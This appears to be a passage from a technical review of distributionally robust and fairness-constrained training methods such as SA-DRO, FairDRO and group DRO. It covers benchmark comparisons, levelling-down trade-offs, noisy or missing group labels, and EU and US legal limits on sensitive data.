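FairDRO lowers DCA on every dataset and also raises balanced accuracy on the two image datasets. Its advantage over the best competing method is much less certain. LBC, a reweighting method, matches it on CivilComments. PL, which treats fairness as a constraint, has a lower DCA on CelebA, although Jung and colleagues write that FairDRO outperforms the baselines there on DCA. FairDRO may still be the better choice on CelebA, because PL's accuracy is 83.2%, almost 5 points lower than FairDRO's. On COMPAS and UTKFace, FairDRO's lead is about the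 size of the variation between seeds.

Another method, MFD, is more accurate than FairDRO on both image datasets. It uses a form of distillation that first trains a teacher network, then trains a second network to match the teacher's internal features while penalising differences between groups. MFD reaches 81.8% on UTKFace, against 79.5% for FairDRO, and 91.0% on CelebA, against 88.0%, though its DCA is also about 2 points higher on both. A developer who values accuracy more could reasonably prefer MFD on images. But MFD requires training an extra network and works only with neural networks, and its DCA on CivilComments was 11.4, hardly better than plain training.

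### What each part of FairDRO contributes

Jung and colleagues also removed parts of FairDRO one at a time. A version with one adversary for all labels, instead of one per label, had a lower DCA than the full method on Adult (1.6 versus 2.0) but a higher one on the other three datasets tested. On UTKFace its DCA was 20.8, which was worse than with plain training. Separate adversaries therefore seem useful, though not always necessary.

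Replacing the adversary with a direct penalty on accuracy gaps raised DCA from 2.0 to 4.9 on Adult and from 5.2 to 8.6 on COMPAS. Jung and colleagues conclude that reweighting is essential. But the direct penalty uses cross-entropy, whereas FairDRO's adversary uses error rates, so the comparison changes two things. A third version, which penalised the standard deviation of the groups' cross-entropy losses, had a lower DCA than FairDRO on UTKFace (12.3 against 14.3) but was 2 points less accurate. It failed to converge on CivilComments.

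Smoothing the weights made a large difference only on Adult, where DCA fell from 5.8 to 2.0 and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. On COMPAS, DCA fell by 0.3 points, much less than the variation between seeds.

The most informative comparison is of each method's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. The table gives these accuracies for the settings that Jung and colleagues chose for each method to get a low DCA.

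| Dataset | Plain training | Group DRO | FairDRO, no negative weights | FairDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.9% | 78.6% | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| COMPAS | 50.8% | 57.6% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| UTKFace | 61.0% | 61.0% | 66.5% | 65.8% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 69.7% | 67.2% | 62.9% |

On Adult, FairDRO levels down, making accuracy more equal but classifying the worst-off group less accurately than plain training does. Group DRO does best for the worst-off group on three of the four datasets, even though its settings were not chosen for this purpose. Forbidding negative weights in FairDRO never lowers the worst-off group's accuracy, and on CivilComments it raises that accuracy by more than 4 points. It also raises DCA on three datasets but lowers it slightly on UTKFace. A developer who cares more about the worst-off group than about equality should therefore keep the weights non-negative.

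### Weaknesses of the experiments

Lei and colleagues created the 80/20 imbalance by resampling. In Jung and colleagues' counts, the majority makes up about two thirds of both COMPAS and Adult, so the pull toward the majority should also exist in the original data. But at those proportions a radius of 0.11 to 0.14 would be enough to allow equal weights, compared with 0.5625 at 80/20. Experiments on the original proportions would show how much the adversary matters when the imbalance is less extreme.

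The test data also have the same mix of groups as the training data. SA-DRO trains for an unfavourable mix, so the obvious test is to measure the classifier on one. The main results include neither the worst-case loss nor each group's accuracy. Lei and colleagues write that accuracy for the subgroups changed only slightly, which would mean that the minority gained little. With an 80/20 split, overall accuracy cannot show whether the minority gained. On COMPAS, for example, overall accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could happen if accuracy rose by 4 points for white defendants and fell by 2 points for everyone else.

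Balanced accuracy avoids that problem, but it can hide a loss of accuracy for a much larger group. In CelebA, it gives 1,567 blond men the same influence as 67,054 men with other hair colours. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they chose the measure because always predicting a low income on Adult gives 75.2% ordinary accuracy and a DCA of zero. Both concerns are sound, and reporting accuracy for each group would address them. Readers can't compare the two methods from the published figures, even on the three datasets they share, because the papers use different measures of both accuracy and fairness.

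FairDRO's standard deviations leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of training and test records. On COMPAS, plain logistic regression has a standard deviation of 0.00 for both accuracy and DCA, which implies that all four runs used the same records. If a fifth of COMPAS served as the test set, it would include about 164 white reoffenders, and the measured accuracy for them would have a standard error of about 4 points. FairDRO leads its closest rival on COMPAS by 0.8 points. Jung and colleagues also don't mention separate validation data in their rule for choosing each method's settings. If they chose the settings on the test data, all the results are somewhat too good.

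The datasets further limit the conclusions. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and COMPAS became a standard test after a news investigation in 2016. Lei and colleagues point to published criticism of COMPAS and say that their results concern the algorithms, not the people in the data. SA-DRO's adversary also had only two groups to weight in each test. Lei and colleagues tested only KDE with four groups, defined by sex and race.

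The most important gap is the lack of published SA-DRO results at a fixed radius, even though the radius defines the method. FairDRO's trade-off plots cover many radii, but its tables do not give the radius used for each result. The missing SA-DRO experiment would take little compute, since the COMPAS training set has only 2,500 records. A developer could train at radii of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5625 and 1, with several random splits, and record the final weights and each group's accuracy. If the simple model is right, the common rate should reach the midpoint only when the radius allows roughly equal weights.

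## Independent comparisons and who bears the cost

The independent comparisons below all test group DRO, not SA-DRO or FairDRO. Group DRO is only one extreme of SA-DRO, the case with no limit on the adversary and no fairness penalty.

### Hospital records and medical images

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared plain training with five versions of group DRO and three simpler alternatives: training a separate model for each group, training on batches with equal numbers from each group, and choosing the trained model with the best worst-group result. The models predicted deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions within 30 days, using records from three hospital databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. The researchers grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity.

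No approach consistently beat plain training, and the simpler alternatives typically did better than group DRO. In predicting deaths in the largest database, group DRO's only gain was slightly more accurate risk estimates for patients aged 75 to 90. When patients were grouped by age, group DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

The difference in death rates may explain this. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that predicted only each group's death rate would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. An adversary that compares losses therefore shifts weight to older patients even if the model's predictions for them are good. The version of group DRO that subtracted this part of the loss harmed performance least.

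The comparison put group DRO at somewhat of a disadvantage. Pfohl and colleagues trained it with the network size, learning rate and dropout that had worked best for plain training, although Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO needs its own regularisation.

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared eleven methods on ten sets of medical images, tuning each method separately, including group DRO's penalty on large parameters. Its main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. No method was significantly better than plain training. Group DRO had a higher worst-group AUC than plain training in 8 of 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. It had a higher worst-group AUC than resampling, which shows the model every group equally often, in 11 of the 18.

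Five of the eight wins over plain training came on datasets with at most 550 scans, where results are very noisy. On one set of brain scans, group DRO raised the worst-group AUC from 78.5 to 90.7 with patients grouped by sex, but lowered it from 92.4 to 72.7 with patients grouped by age. The two chest X-ray datasets are much better evidence because they have more than 220,000 images each. On those, group DRO lowered the worst-group AUC in five of six cases and the overall AUC in all six.

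Of the eleven methods, Group DRO had the best average rank for keeping gaps between groups small, but it came fifth for worst-group AUC and seventh for overall AUC. When Zong and colleagues tested the trained models on images from a different source, Group DRO came last for worst-group AUC. Training for a different mix of groups evidently did not make the models robust to other differences between hospitals and scanners.

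### Balancing the groups instead

Developers can also give every group equal weight without an adversary. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of doing this, sampling all groups equally often and discarding records until every group is the size of the smallest. Each group combines the label with another attribute, as in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. The table shows the worst group's accuracy, averaged over five runs.

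| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding records | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, the same as equal sampling and slightly below the 82.2% from discarding records. Discarding records leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, yet it gives the best result there. Training was also about seven times faster than with group DRO.

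Plain training does much better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, where its best worst-group accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by about 15 points for both plain training and group DRO. Much of the benefit of group labels therefore came from using them to choose among trained models, which requires no adversary.

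### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Group DRO has not done much better in newer tests. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, used over 10,000 hours of GPU time to tune and test methods on seven image datasets with two groups each. They compared each group's result with that of a carefully tuned plain model. The table shows how many datasets had each outcome on the test data.

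| Method | Both groups better | Only the worse-off group better | Only the better-off group better | Both groups worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to training images | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Penalty on group differences | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The most successful method makes random changes to the training images and doesn't use group labels. Group DRO had looked better on the validation data, where it helped the worse-off group on five datasets instead of two. On three of the five datasets where both groups did worse, the gap between them still narrowed. On FairFace, for example, the gap fell from 0.87 to 0.60 points while the worse-off group's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 65.2%.

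Most of these losses are smaller than 1 point, so the counts make group DRO look worse than it was. The selection rule may also have hurt its results. If no version of a method improved both groups on the validation data, Tan and colleagues chose the version with the smallest gap among those that helped the worse-off group, even if another version helped that group more.

Group DRO did better in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which tested ways to correct models that had learned a misleading shortcut. It raised the average accuracy across groups on most datasets, usually by more than retraining only the network's last layer did. It often needed several hundred passes over the data, but almost all the training sets had only 800 examples, so no run took more than two hours.

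The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of method. One chest X-ray model worked better for one sex, and resampling by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the model used chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women, as signs of disease. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, recreated this situation in four datasets, applied group DRO and three other methods to many groupings, and found that some groupings gave worse results than no correction.

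Their setup shows a limit of weighting whole groups. In the training data, a shortcut gives the right answer for 95% of one group and 80% of the other, but in the test data it is right for only 50% of each. An adversary that weights the two groups can only create training mixes in which the shortcut works for 80% to 95% of people, whereas one that weights combinations of shortcut and label can reach 50%. SA-DRO weights whole sensitive groups, so it would have the same limit if sex were the sensitive attribute.

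### What carries over to a limited adversary

If plain training and group DRO give similar results on new data, an intermediate radius is unlikely to do much better. But a small radius should avoid most of group DRO's loss of overall accuracy on datasets such as the chest X-rays.

A small radius could prevent the gain in cases where large changes in weight help. Equal weights require a radius of 6.4 for the four Waterbirds groups and 7.1 for the CelebA groups, far more than the 0.5625 required for two groups split 80/20.

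The benchmark of Tan and colleagues also supports treating parity as a separate task. Without a fairness penalty, group DRO brought the groups' prediction rates closer on only three of seven datasets, while the penalty on group differences did so on six. On a skin-lesion dataset, the penalty raised the parity score from 81 to 97 out of 100 but lowered AUC from 88.4 to 85.0. None of these benchmarks combines a parity penalty with an adversary, so they don't show whether SA-DRO's adversary would reduce the penalty's harm to the minority.

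### A minority that pays for parity

Simulations by Ionescu and colleagues show how large that cost can be, though they used fixed weights instead of a penalty. They generated 3,000 datasets for each of six situations, with 10,000 simulated people in each dataset. In the situations that matter most here, a minority makes up 20% of the population, and its true rate of disease is either higher or lower than the majority's 10%. Each training record gets the weight

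P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

which makes group and label independent in the weighted data. The table shows how the weights changed logistic regression's results for the minority. The last column follows from the published changes in missed cases and in the share of people the model flags as sick.

| Minority's true rate | Change in missed-case rate | Missed cases per 10,000 members | False alarms per 10,000 members |
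|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | +6.1 points | 82 more | 72 fewer |
| 7.0% | −11.2 points | 78 fewer | 89 more |

When the minority had the higher rate of disease, the model missed 36.8% of the minority's cases instead of 30.7%. The majority's missed-case rate fell from about 41.0% to 38.9%. The gap between the groups narrowed by about 8 points, and roughly three quarters of this came from missing more cases in the minority.

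In a population of 10,000, the model missed about 16 more cases among the 2,000 people in the minority and about 17 fewer among the 8,000 in the majority. The total number of missed cases barely changed, but a sick member of the minority was far more likely to lose a diagnosis than a sick member of the majority was to gain one.

The minority loses more because the weights move both groups' disease rates toward the overall rate, which the majority largely determines. Here the overall rate is 10.7%, much closer to the majority's 10% than to the minority's 13.5%. In effect, the model flags a member of the minority only if their chance of disease is above about 57%, instead of 50%, while the threshold for the majority falls to about 48%.

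Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Even within the minority, accuracy changed by only 0.1 points because 72 fewer false alarms nearly offset 82 more missed cases, so it would barely show the harm. The same problem could go unnoticed in benchmarks that report only worst-group accuracy.

The result held for all six types of classifier, with the minority's missed-case rate rising by 3.9 to 6.2 points. For a decision tree, the groups' missed-case rates differed by 0.3 points before weighting and by 4.3 points afterwards. However, the labels were accurate, every model knew each person's group, and the other features were unrelated to group. The size of the effect could be quite different in real hospital data.

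The same weights can help when the link between group and label is artificial. Schrouff and colleagues added a misleading link between word endings and ratings to a set of product reviews. On test data without this link, the worst group's accuracy was 39.9% with the weights, compared with 9.2% with label balancing alone.

### Fixed weights and adversarial weights

The fixed weights reduce the influence of sick people in the higher-rate minority and increase the influence of its healthy members, but the minority's total weight stays at 20%, its observed proportion. SA-DRO's adversary instead changes a group's total weight without changing the balance of sick and healthy people within it.

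The lesson from the simulations therefore applies mainly to SA-DRO's parity penalty, which also pushes the groups toward a common rate. Under Zeng and colleagues' earlier formula, exact parity moves the decision threshold four times as far for a 20% minority as for the majority. The adversary can reduce this imbalance by giving the minority more weight.

But the adversary adjusts its weights based on group losses, not missed cases. If the loss counts mistakes, the harm in the simulations would raise the minority's loss by only 0.1 points, and the adversary would hardly change its weights. A developer who cares about missed cases would have to measure them separately.

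FairDRO can respond to missed cases because it has a separate adversary for each true label. But in the simulations the majority had the higher missed-case rate, so FairDRO would shift weight among the sick toward the majority, which would not necessarily help the minority.

### The levelling-down objection

In the simulations, the majority gained something from the minority's loss. Levelling down is worse, because one group loses and nobody gains. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow and colleagues found that large image models typically reach equal performance by getting worse for the better-served group. Zong and colleagues report that Zietlow's team also found that fairness methods often make the model worse for both groups.

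Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell explain the cause in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). A requirement of equality does not specify how to achieve it, so training tends toward whichever way reduces accuracy least. Suppose a screening program finds 90 of 100 cancers in group A and 70 of 100 in group B. Finding 20 more in B would cause 100 more false alarms, a net increase of 80 errors. Missing 20 more in A would avoid 15 false alarms, a net increase of only 5. Either change makes the detection rates equal, but the second reduces accuracy less, even though it leaves 20 more people in A with undetected cancer and helps nobody in B.

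They describe two broad exceptions, which are when model selection fails and when the model is not expressive enough to treat groups differently. The earlier toy model is an example of the second because it must predict one number for everyone, so any change that hurts A helps B. A large network can often change its predictions for one group without changing them for the other, which makes levelling down possible.

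Defenders of group DRO have a good reply to this objection, because raising one group's loss can never lower the highest loss. Han and colleagues identify group DRO with the Rawlsian solution in bargaining theory. But group DRO does not rule out levelling down either. If two groups have error rates of 10% and 30%, raising the first to 30% leaves the objective unchanged.

One remedy is leximin, a tie-breaking rule that compares the second-worst groups when the worst are equal. Han and colleagues discuss this rule for their measure of relative improvement. A limited radius also solves the problem as long as both groups keep some weight. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the unequal classifier scores 18% and the equal one 30%, so training favours the unequal one.

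This protection applies to the training objective, not to results on new people. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, group DRO gave worse results for both groups on five of the seven datasets, even though making both groups worse never improves its objective.

FairDRO's objective lacks even this protection, because its negative weights can reward levelling down. At the largest radius that Jung and colleagues tried, raising the better-served group's error by one point improves the objective almost as much as lowering the other group's error by one point.

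A parity penalty can also make a harmful classifier score better, even with non-negative weights. Suppose the lender can tell exactly who will repay, and λ is 0.9. Approving only those who will repay, 70% of A and 50% of B, causes no errors but incurs a penalty of 0.9 × 20 = 18 points. Approving 60% of each group causes a 10% error rate in both and no penalty, for a score of 10 points at any radius. Minimizing the objective therefore selects the second classifier, which is less accurate for both groups. Group B receives more loans, though, so someone who values approvals more than accuracy would not call this levelling down.

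Refusing 20% of group A, all of whom would have repaid, while changing nothing for B has no such defence. With the penalty but no adversary, this scores 0.8 × 20 = 16 points, which is still better than the 18 for making no mistakes. The adversary can remove this advantage by shifting weight to A. At a radius above 0.0625, A's weight exceeds 0.9 and the harmful classifier scores more than 18. If λ is above 1, however, making no mistakes incurs a penalty of more than 20 points, and no radius is large enough to remove the advantage.

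## Noisy, missing and legally restricted group labels

SA-DRO needs a group label for every training record, but many organisations have only unreliable labels or none at all. People may hide their religion or sexual orientation, for instance, and some developers guess a person's race from a name, photograph or address.

### How wrong labels distort the weights

Suppose the lender's records mislabel a random 10% of group A and 10% of group B. Recorded group B then has 260 people, of whom 180 belong there. If the true error rates are 5% for A and 25% for B, the measured rates are 5.5% and 18.8%, so the gap the adversary uses to set the weights shrinks from 20 points to 13.3. At a radius of 0.25, the adversary can raise recorded B's weight to 0.48, but almost a third of that weight goes to members of A. The real members of B then receive 35% of the total weight, compared with 40% if the labels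 were correct.

The measured gap in approval rates shrinks in the same proportion, so a measured gap of 3 points means a true gap of 4.5. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) credits Lamy and colleagues with showing that, for two groups, a developer only has to set a stricter limit on the measured gap. This works only if the mistakes are random. If refused members of B are more likely than approved ones to be recorded as A, equal measured rates can hide a real gap.

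### A ball around each recorded group

Wang and colleagues' first method guards against the worst pattern of mistakes in the group labels. Suppose a lender's records list 200 people as B, but 20 of them belong to A, and another 20 members of B are listed as A. The lender approves 80 of the 200 people listed as B, or 40%. If it approved all 20 mislabeled members of A and refused all 20 mislabeled members of B, the true approval rate in B is only 30%. If it did the reverse, the true rate is 50%.

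In general, if a share γ_j of group j's members have the wrong label and the recorded group has the right size, the total variation distance between the true and recorded groups is at most γ_j. A classifier that satisfies a fairness limit on the recorded groups can therefore exceed it by up to γ_j on the true ones. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues minimise the average loss subject to

max over p̃_j with TV(p̃_j, p̂_j) ≤ γ_j of V_j(θ, p̃_j) ≤ 0, for every group j

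Here p̂_j is the distribution of people recorded in group j, and V_j is the amount by which the group's treatment exceeds the limit. The ball contains the true group's distribution, so any classifier that meets this constraint also meets the limit for the true group.

Training again uses projected descent–ascent, with an added multiplier on each constraint that rises while the classifier violates it. The adversary has one weight for every combination of record and group, almost 88,000 in the test on the Adult dataset.

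SA-DRO's ball lets the adversary change how much each group counts, while Wang and colleagues' ball lets it change who belongs to each group. Neither ball allows both changes, so a developer with unreliable labels who also wants protection against an unfavourable mix of groups would need both.

The condition on group size matters. In the earlier example with random mistakes, only 10% of B's members have the wrong label, but 80 of the 260 people recorded in B, or 31%, belong to other groups, so the distance can reach 31%. A safe radius is the larger of these two percentages.

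### Soft group assignments and the results

Wang and colleagues' second method needs a small extra dataset with both true and recorded groups. The developer uses it to estimate how likely people in each recorded group are to belong to each true group. The adversary may vary these probabilities with the label and the prediction, as long as they average to the estimates. For example, if 90% of the people recorded in B truly belong to B, the adversary could set this share to 75% among the approved and 100% among the refused. It cannot count anyone more than once, whereas with the ball it can put the weight of many people on a single record.

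Wang and colleagues prove that one version of this method converges. That version requires an exact solver for a non-convex problem and returns a random mix of classifiers, so in their experiments they used a simpler version that has no convergence proof. The ball method has no convergence proof either.

The researchers tested linear classifiers on Adult, with three racial groups, and on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, with three levels of education. On Adult, the classifier had to identify high earners in each group at a rate no more than 5 percentage points below its overall rate. On the credit data, the limit was 3 points and also covered false positives. They randomly changed 10% to 50% of the group labels. A negative violation in the table means that the classifier met the limit for the true groups, on average over ten splits.

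| Data and wrong labels | Error, ball | Violation, ball | Error, soft | Violation, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 10% | 15.2% | +0.2 points | 14.8% | −4.8 points |
| Adult, 30% | 21.6% | −4.4 points | 15.8% | +0.2 points |
| Adult, 50% | 21.9% | −3.0 points | 21.8% | +0.4 points |
| Credit, 10% | 20.6% | −0.6 points | 18.2% | 0.0 points |
| Credit, 30% | 21.2% | −0.6 points | 19.8% | −2.5 points |
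| Credit, 50% | 21.1% | −1.5 points | 21.1% | −1.4 points |

When the fairness constraint was enforced with correct group labels, the error was 14.6% on Adult and 18.0% on the credit data, about the same as without a constraint. Enforcing it with the wrong labels also kept the error low, but violations for the true groups grew with the noise. The robust methods kept violations near or below zero but were much less accurate. At 50% noise on Adult, they misclassified about 22% of people, compared with about 24% if everyone were predicted to have a low income.

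The guarantee doesn't fully explain these results. Randomly changing group labels among three groups pushes every recorded share toward one third. The condition on group size therefore holds only if the groups are equally large, and Adult's racial groups are far from equal in size.

The adversary also seems to have missed the worst case. With 20% of labels wrong, it can shift 20% of a recorded group's weight. For a minority group in Adult, that is enough to move all the weight on high earners the classifier finds to high earners it misses. The constraint can then hold only if the classifier finds at most 5% of all high earners, or all of them. Finding at most 5% implies an error of at least about 23%, but the published error at this noise level is 20.0%. The classifier still met the limit for the true groups, so a weaker adversary than the theory requires may be enough when label errors are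 random.

### Probabilities instead of labels

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) introduces PG-DRO, which adapts group DRO to uncertain group membership. An applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to group B has weight 0.7 in B's loss and 0.3 in A's. SA-DRO could use group losses computed this way without any other change.

In what appears to be the CelebA test, PG-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% with 988 group labels, about the same as the 88.7% that group DRO reached with 182,637. PG-DRO has no adversary to guard against bad estimates of the group probabilities. Even accurate probabilities give the right group loss only if, among people with the same probability, the groups have the same average loss. This condition could fail if, for example, the classifier makes more mistakes on members of B than on members of A with similar names and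 addresses.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Without group labels, a developer cannot compute a group's loss. Hashimoto and colleagues require only a minimum group size α, the smallest share of the data that any protected group may make up. Their adversary reweights individual records within a chi-squared ball large enough to contain every group of at least that size.

To put all the weight on a group of share α, the adversary multiplies its members' weights by 1/α and everyone else's by zero. The divergence is

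α (1/α − 1)² + (1 − α) = 1/α − 1

A ball of this radius therefore contains every group of share α or more, and the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the loss of each, including groups nobody has thought of. For a minimum share of 20%, the radius is 4. Hashimoto and colleagues use (1/α − 1)², which gives 16. This radius is still valid for groups smaller than half of the data, but it is much larger than necessary.

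To train the classifier, the developer minimises the average of max(0, loss − η)² for a threshold η, then searches for the best η. Records with losses below η add nothing to this average, and those with the highest losses add the most.

The limit can be very loose. The lender's first classifier errs on 9% of all applicants. If all its mistakes fell within one group that made up 20% of applicants, that group's error rate would be 45%, but the chi-squared limit at a radius of 4 is 66%. At a radius of 16, the limit is 100% for this classifier and for any other with an error rate above 5.9%. This is an extreme case of Hu and colleagues' objection to balls over single records. The limit is more useful with smooth losses, especially if losses differ more between groups than within them.

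Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the high-loss records it protects may not match any group that suffers discrimination. The method also gives more weight to wrongly labelled records and outliers, which are hard to distinguish in the data from a small group of badly served people.

### When badly served users leave

A service that retrains on its users' data can lose a minority group over time. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, each group receives new users every round, and users with higher losses are more likely to leave.

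Even a fair starting point can be unstable. Suppose two equally large groups have correct answers of −1 and 1, the loss is the squared distance, and a fraction e^(−loss) of each group's users stays each round. Plain training predicts 0 and treats both groups equally. If one group becomes slightly larger, the prediction moves toward that group's answer, so the group's loss falls and more of its members stay. Each round enlarges a small imbalance by about 10%.

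In a simulated classification task with two groups that began at the same size, accuracy for the shrinking group usually collapsed after about 300 rounds of plain training. With the chi-squared ball, accuracy stayed at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that no group falls below the minimum size if the worst-case loss stays under a threshold in every round, though they concede that this condition is hard to check in practice.

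They also tested autocomplete systems with 1,000 responses from online workers, who retyped tweets in African-American or Standard-American English. For the minority dialect, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Results for the majority dialect fell slightly. These responses are a useful measure of people's reactions, but the researchers assigned workers to a dialect regardless of how they spoke, and simulated the repeated retraining from their answers.

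Later methods limit how the adversary can weight individual records. Lahoti and colleagues proposed adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) in 2020. In ARL, a second network sets the weights from each record's features and label, so it can raise the weight of a recognisable type of person much more easily than that of scattered mistakes.

### A comparison under noisy labels

In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) compared 14 classifiers, including both of Wang and colleagues' methods, Hashimoto and colleagues' method and ARL, on four datasets. They flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90%, and measured fairness with the true labels.

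Both of Wang and colleagues' methods had poor accuracy at all noise levels, as did Hashimoto and colleagues' method on two datasets. ARL did consistently well, as did a method designed for labels deliberately scrambled for privacy and two ordinary fairness methods that don't account for noise. One of those two reweights combinations of group and label.

This is weaker evidence of tolerance to noise than it seems. When labels are flipped with 50% probability, they contain no information about sex, so they cannot be why a method treats men and women equally. On two of the datasets, even the classifiers without a fairness constraint had roughly equal odds. The fairness measure also averages the signed gaps in true and false positive rates, so a gap of +10 points in one and −10 in the other counts as perfect fairness.

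The poor accuracy of the robust methods is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with Wang and colleagues' own results. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that a developer using ARL still needs some group data to test the classifier and monitor it after release.

### What the law allows

In the EU, race, religion and health, but not sex, are special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only on specific legal grounds. Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the rule to a new Article 4a.

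An organisation may process the data only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must also secure the data, restrict access, keep the data from other parties, document its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A developer who retrains with SA-DRO might therefore have to collect the labels again. The main duties for high-risk systems begin only in December 2027 or August 2028, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

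In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgage monitoring, so many lenders would have to infer the labels. In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. Leaving the group out of the classifier's inputs avoids such explicit adjustments, but neither law mentions group weights in training, so the legal status of these weights is less clear.
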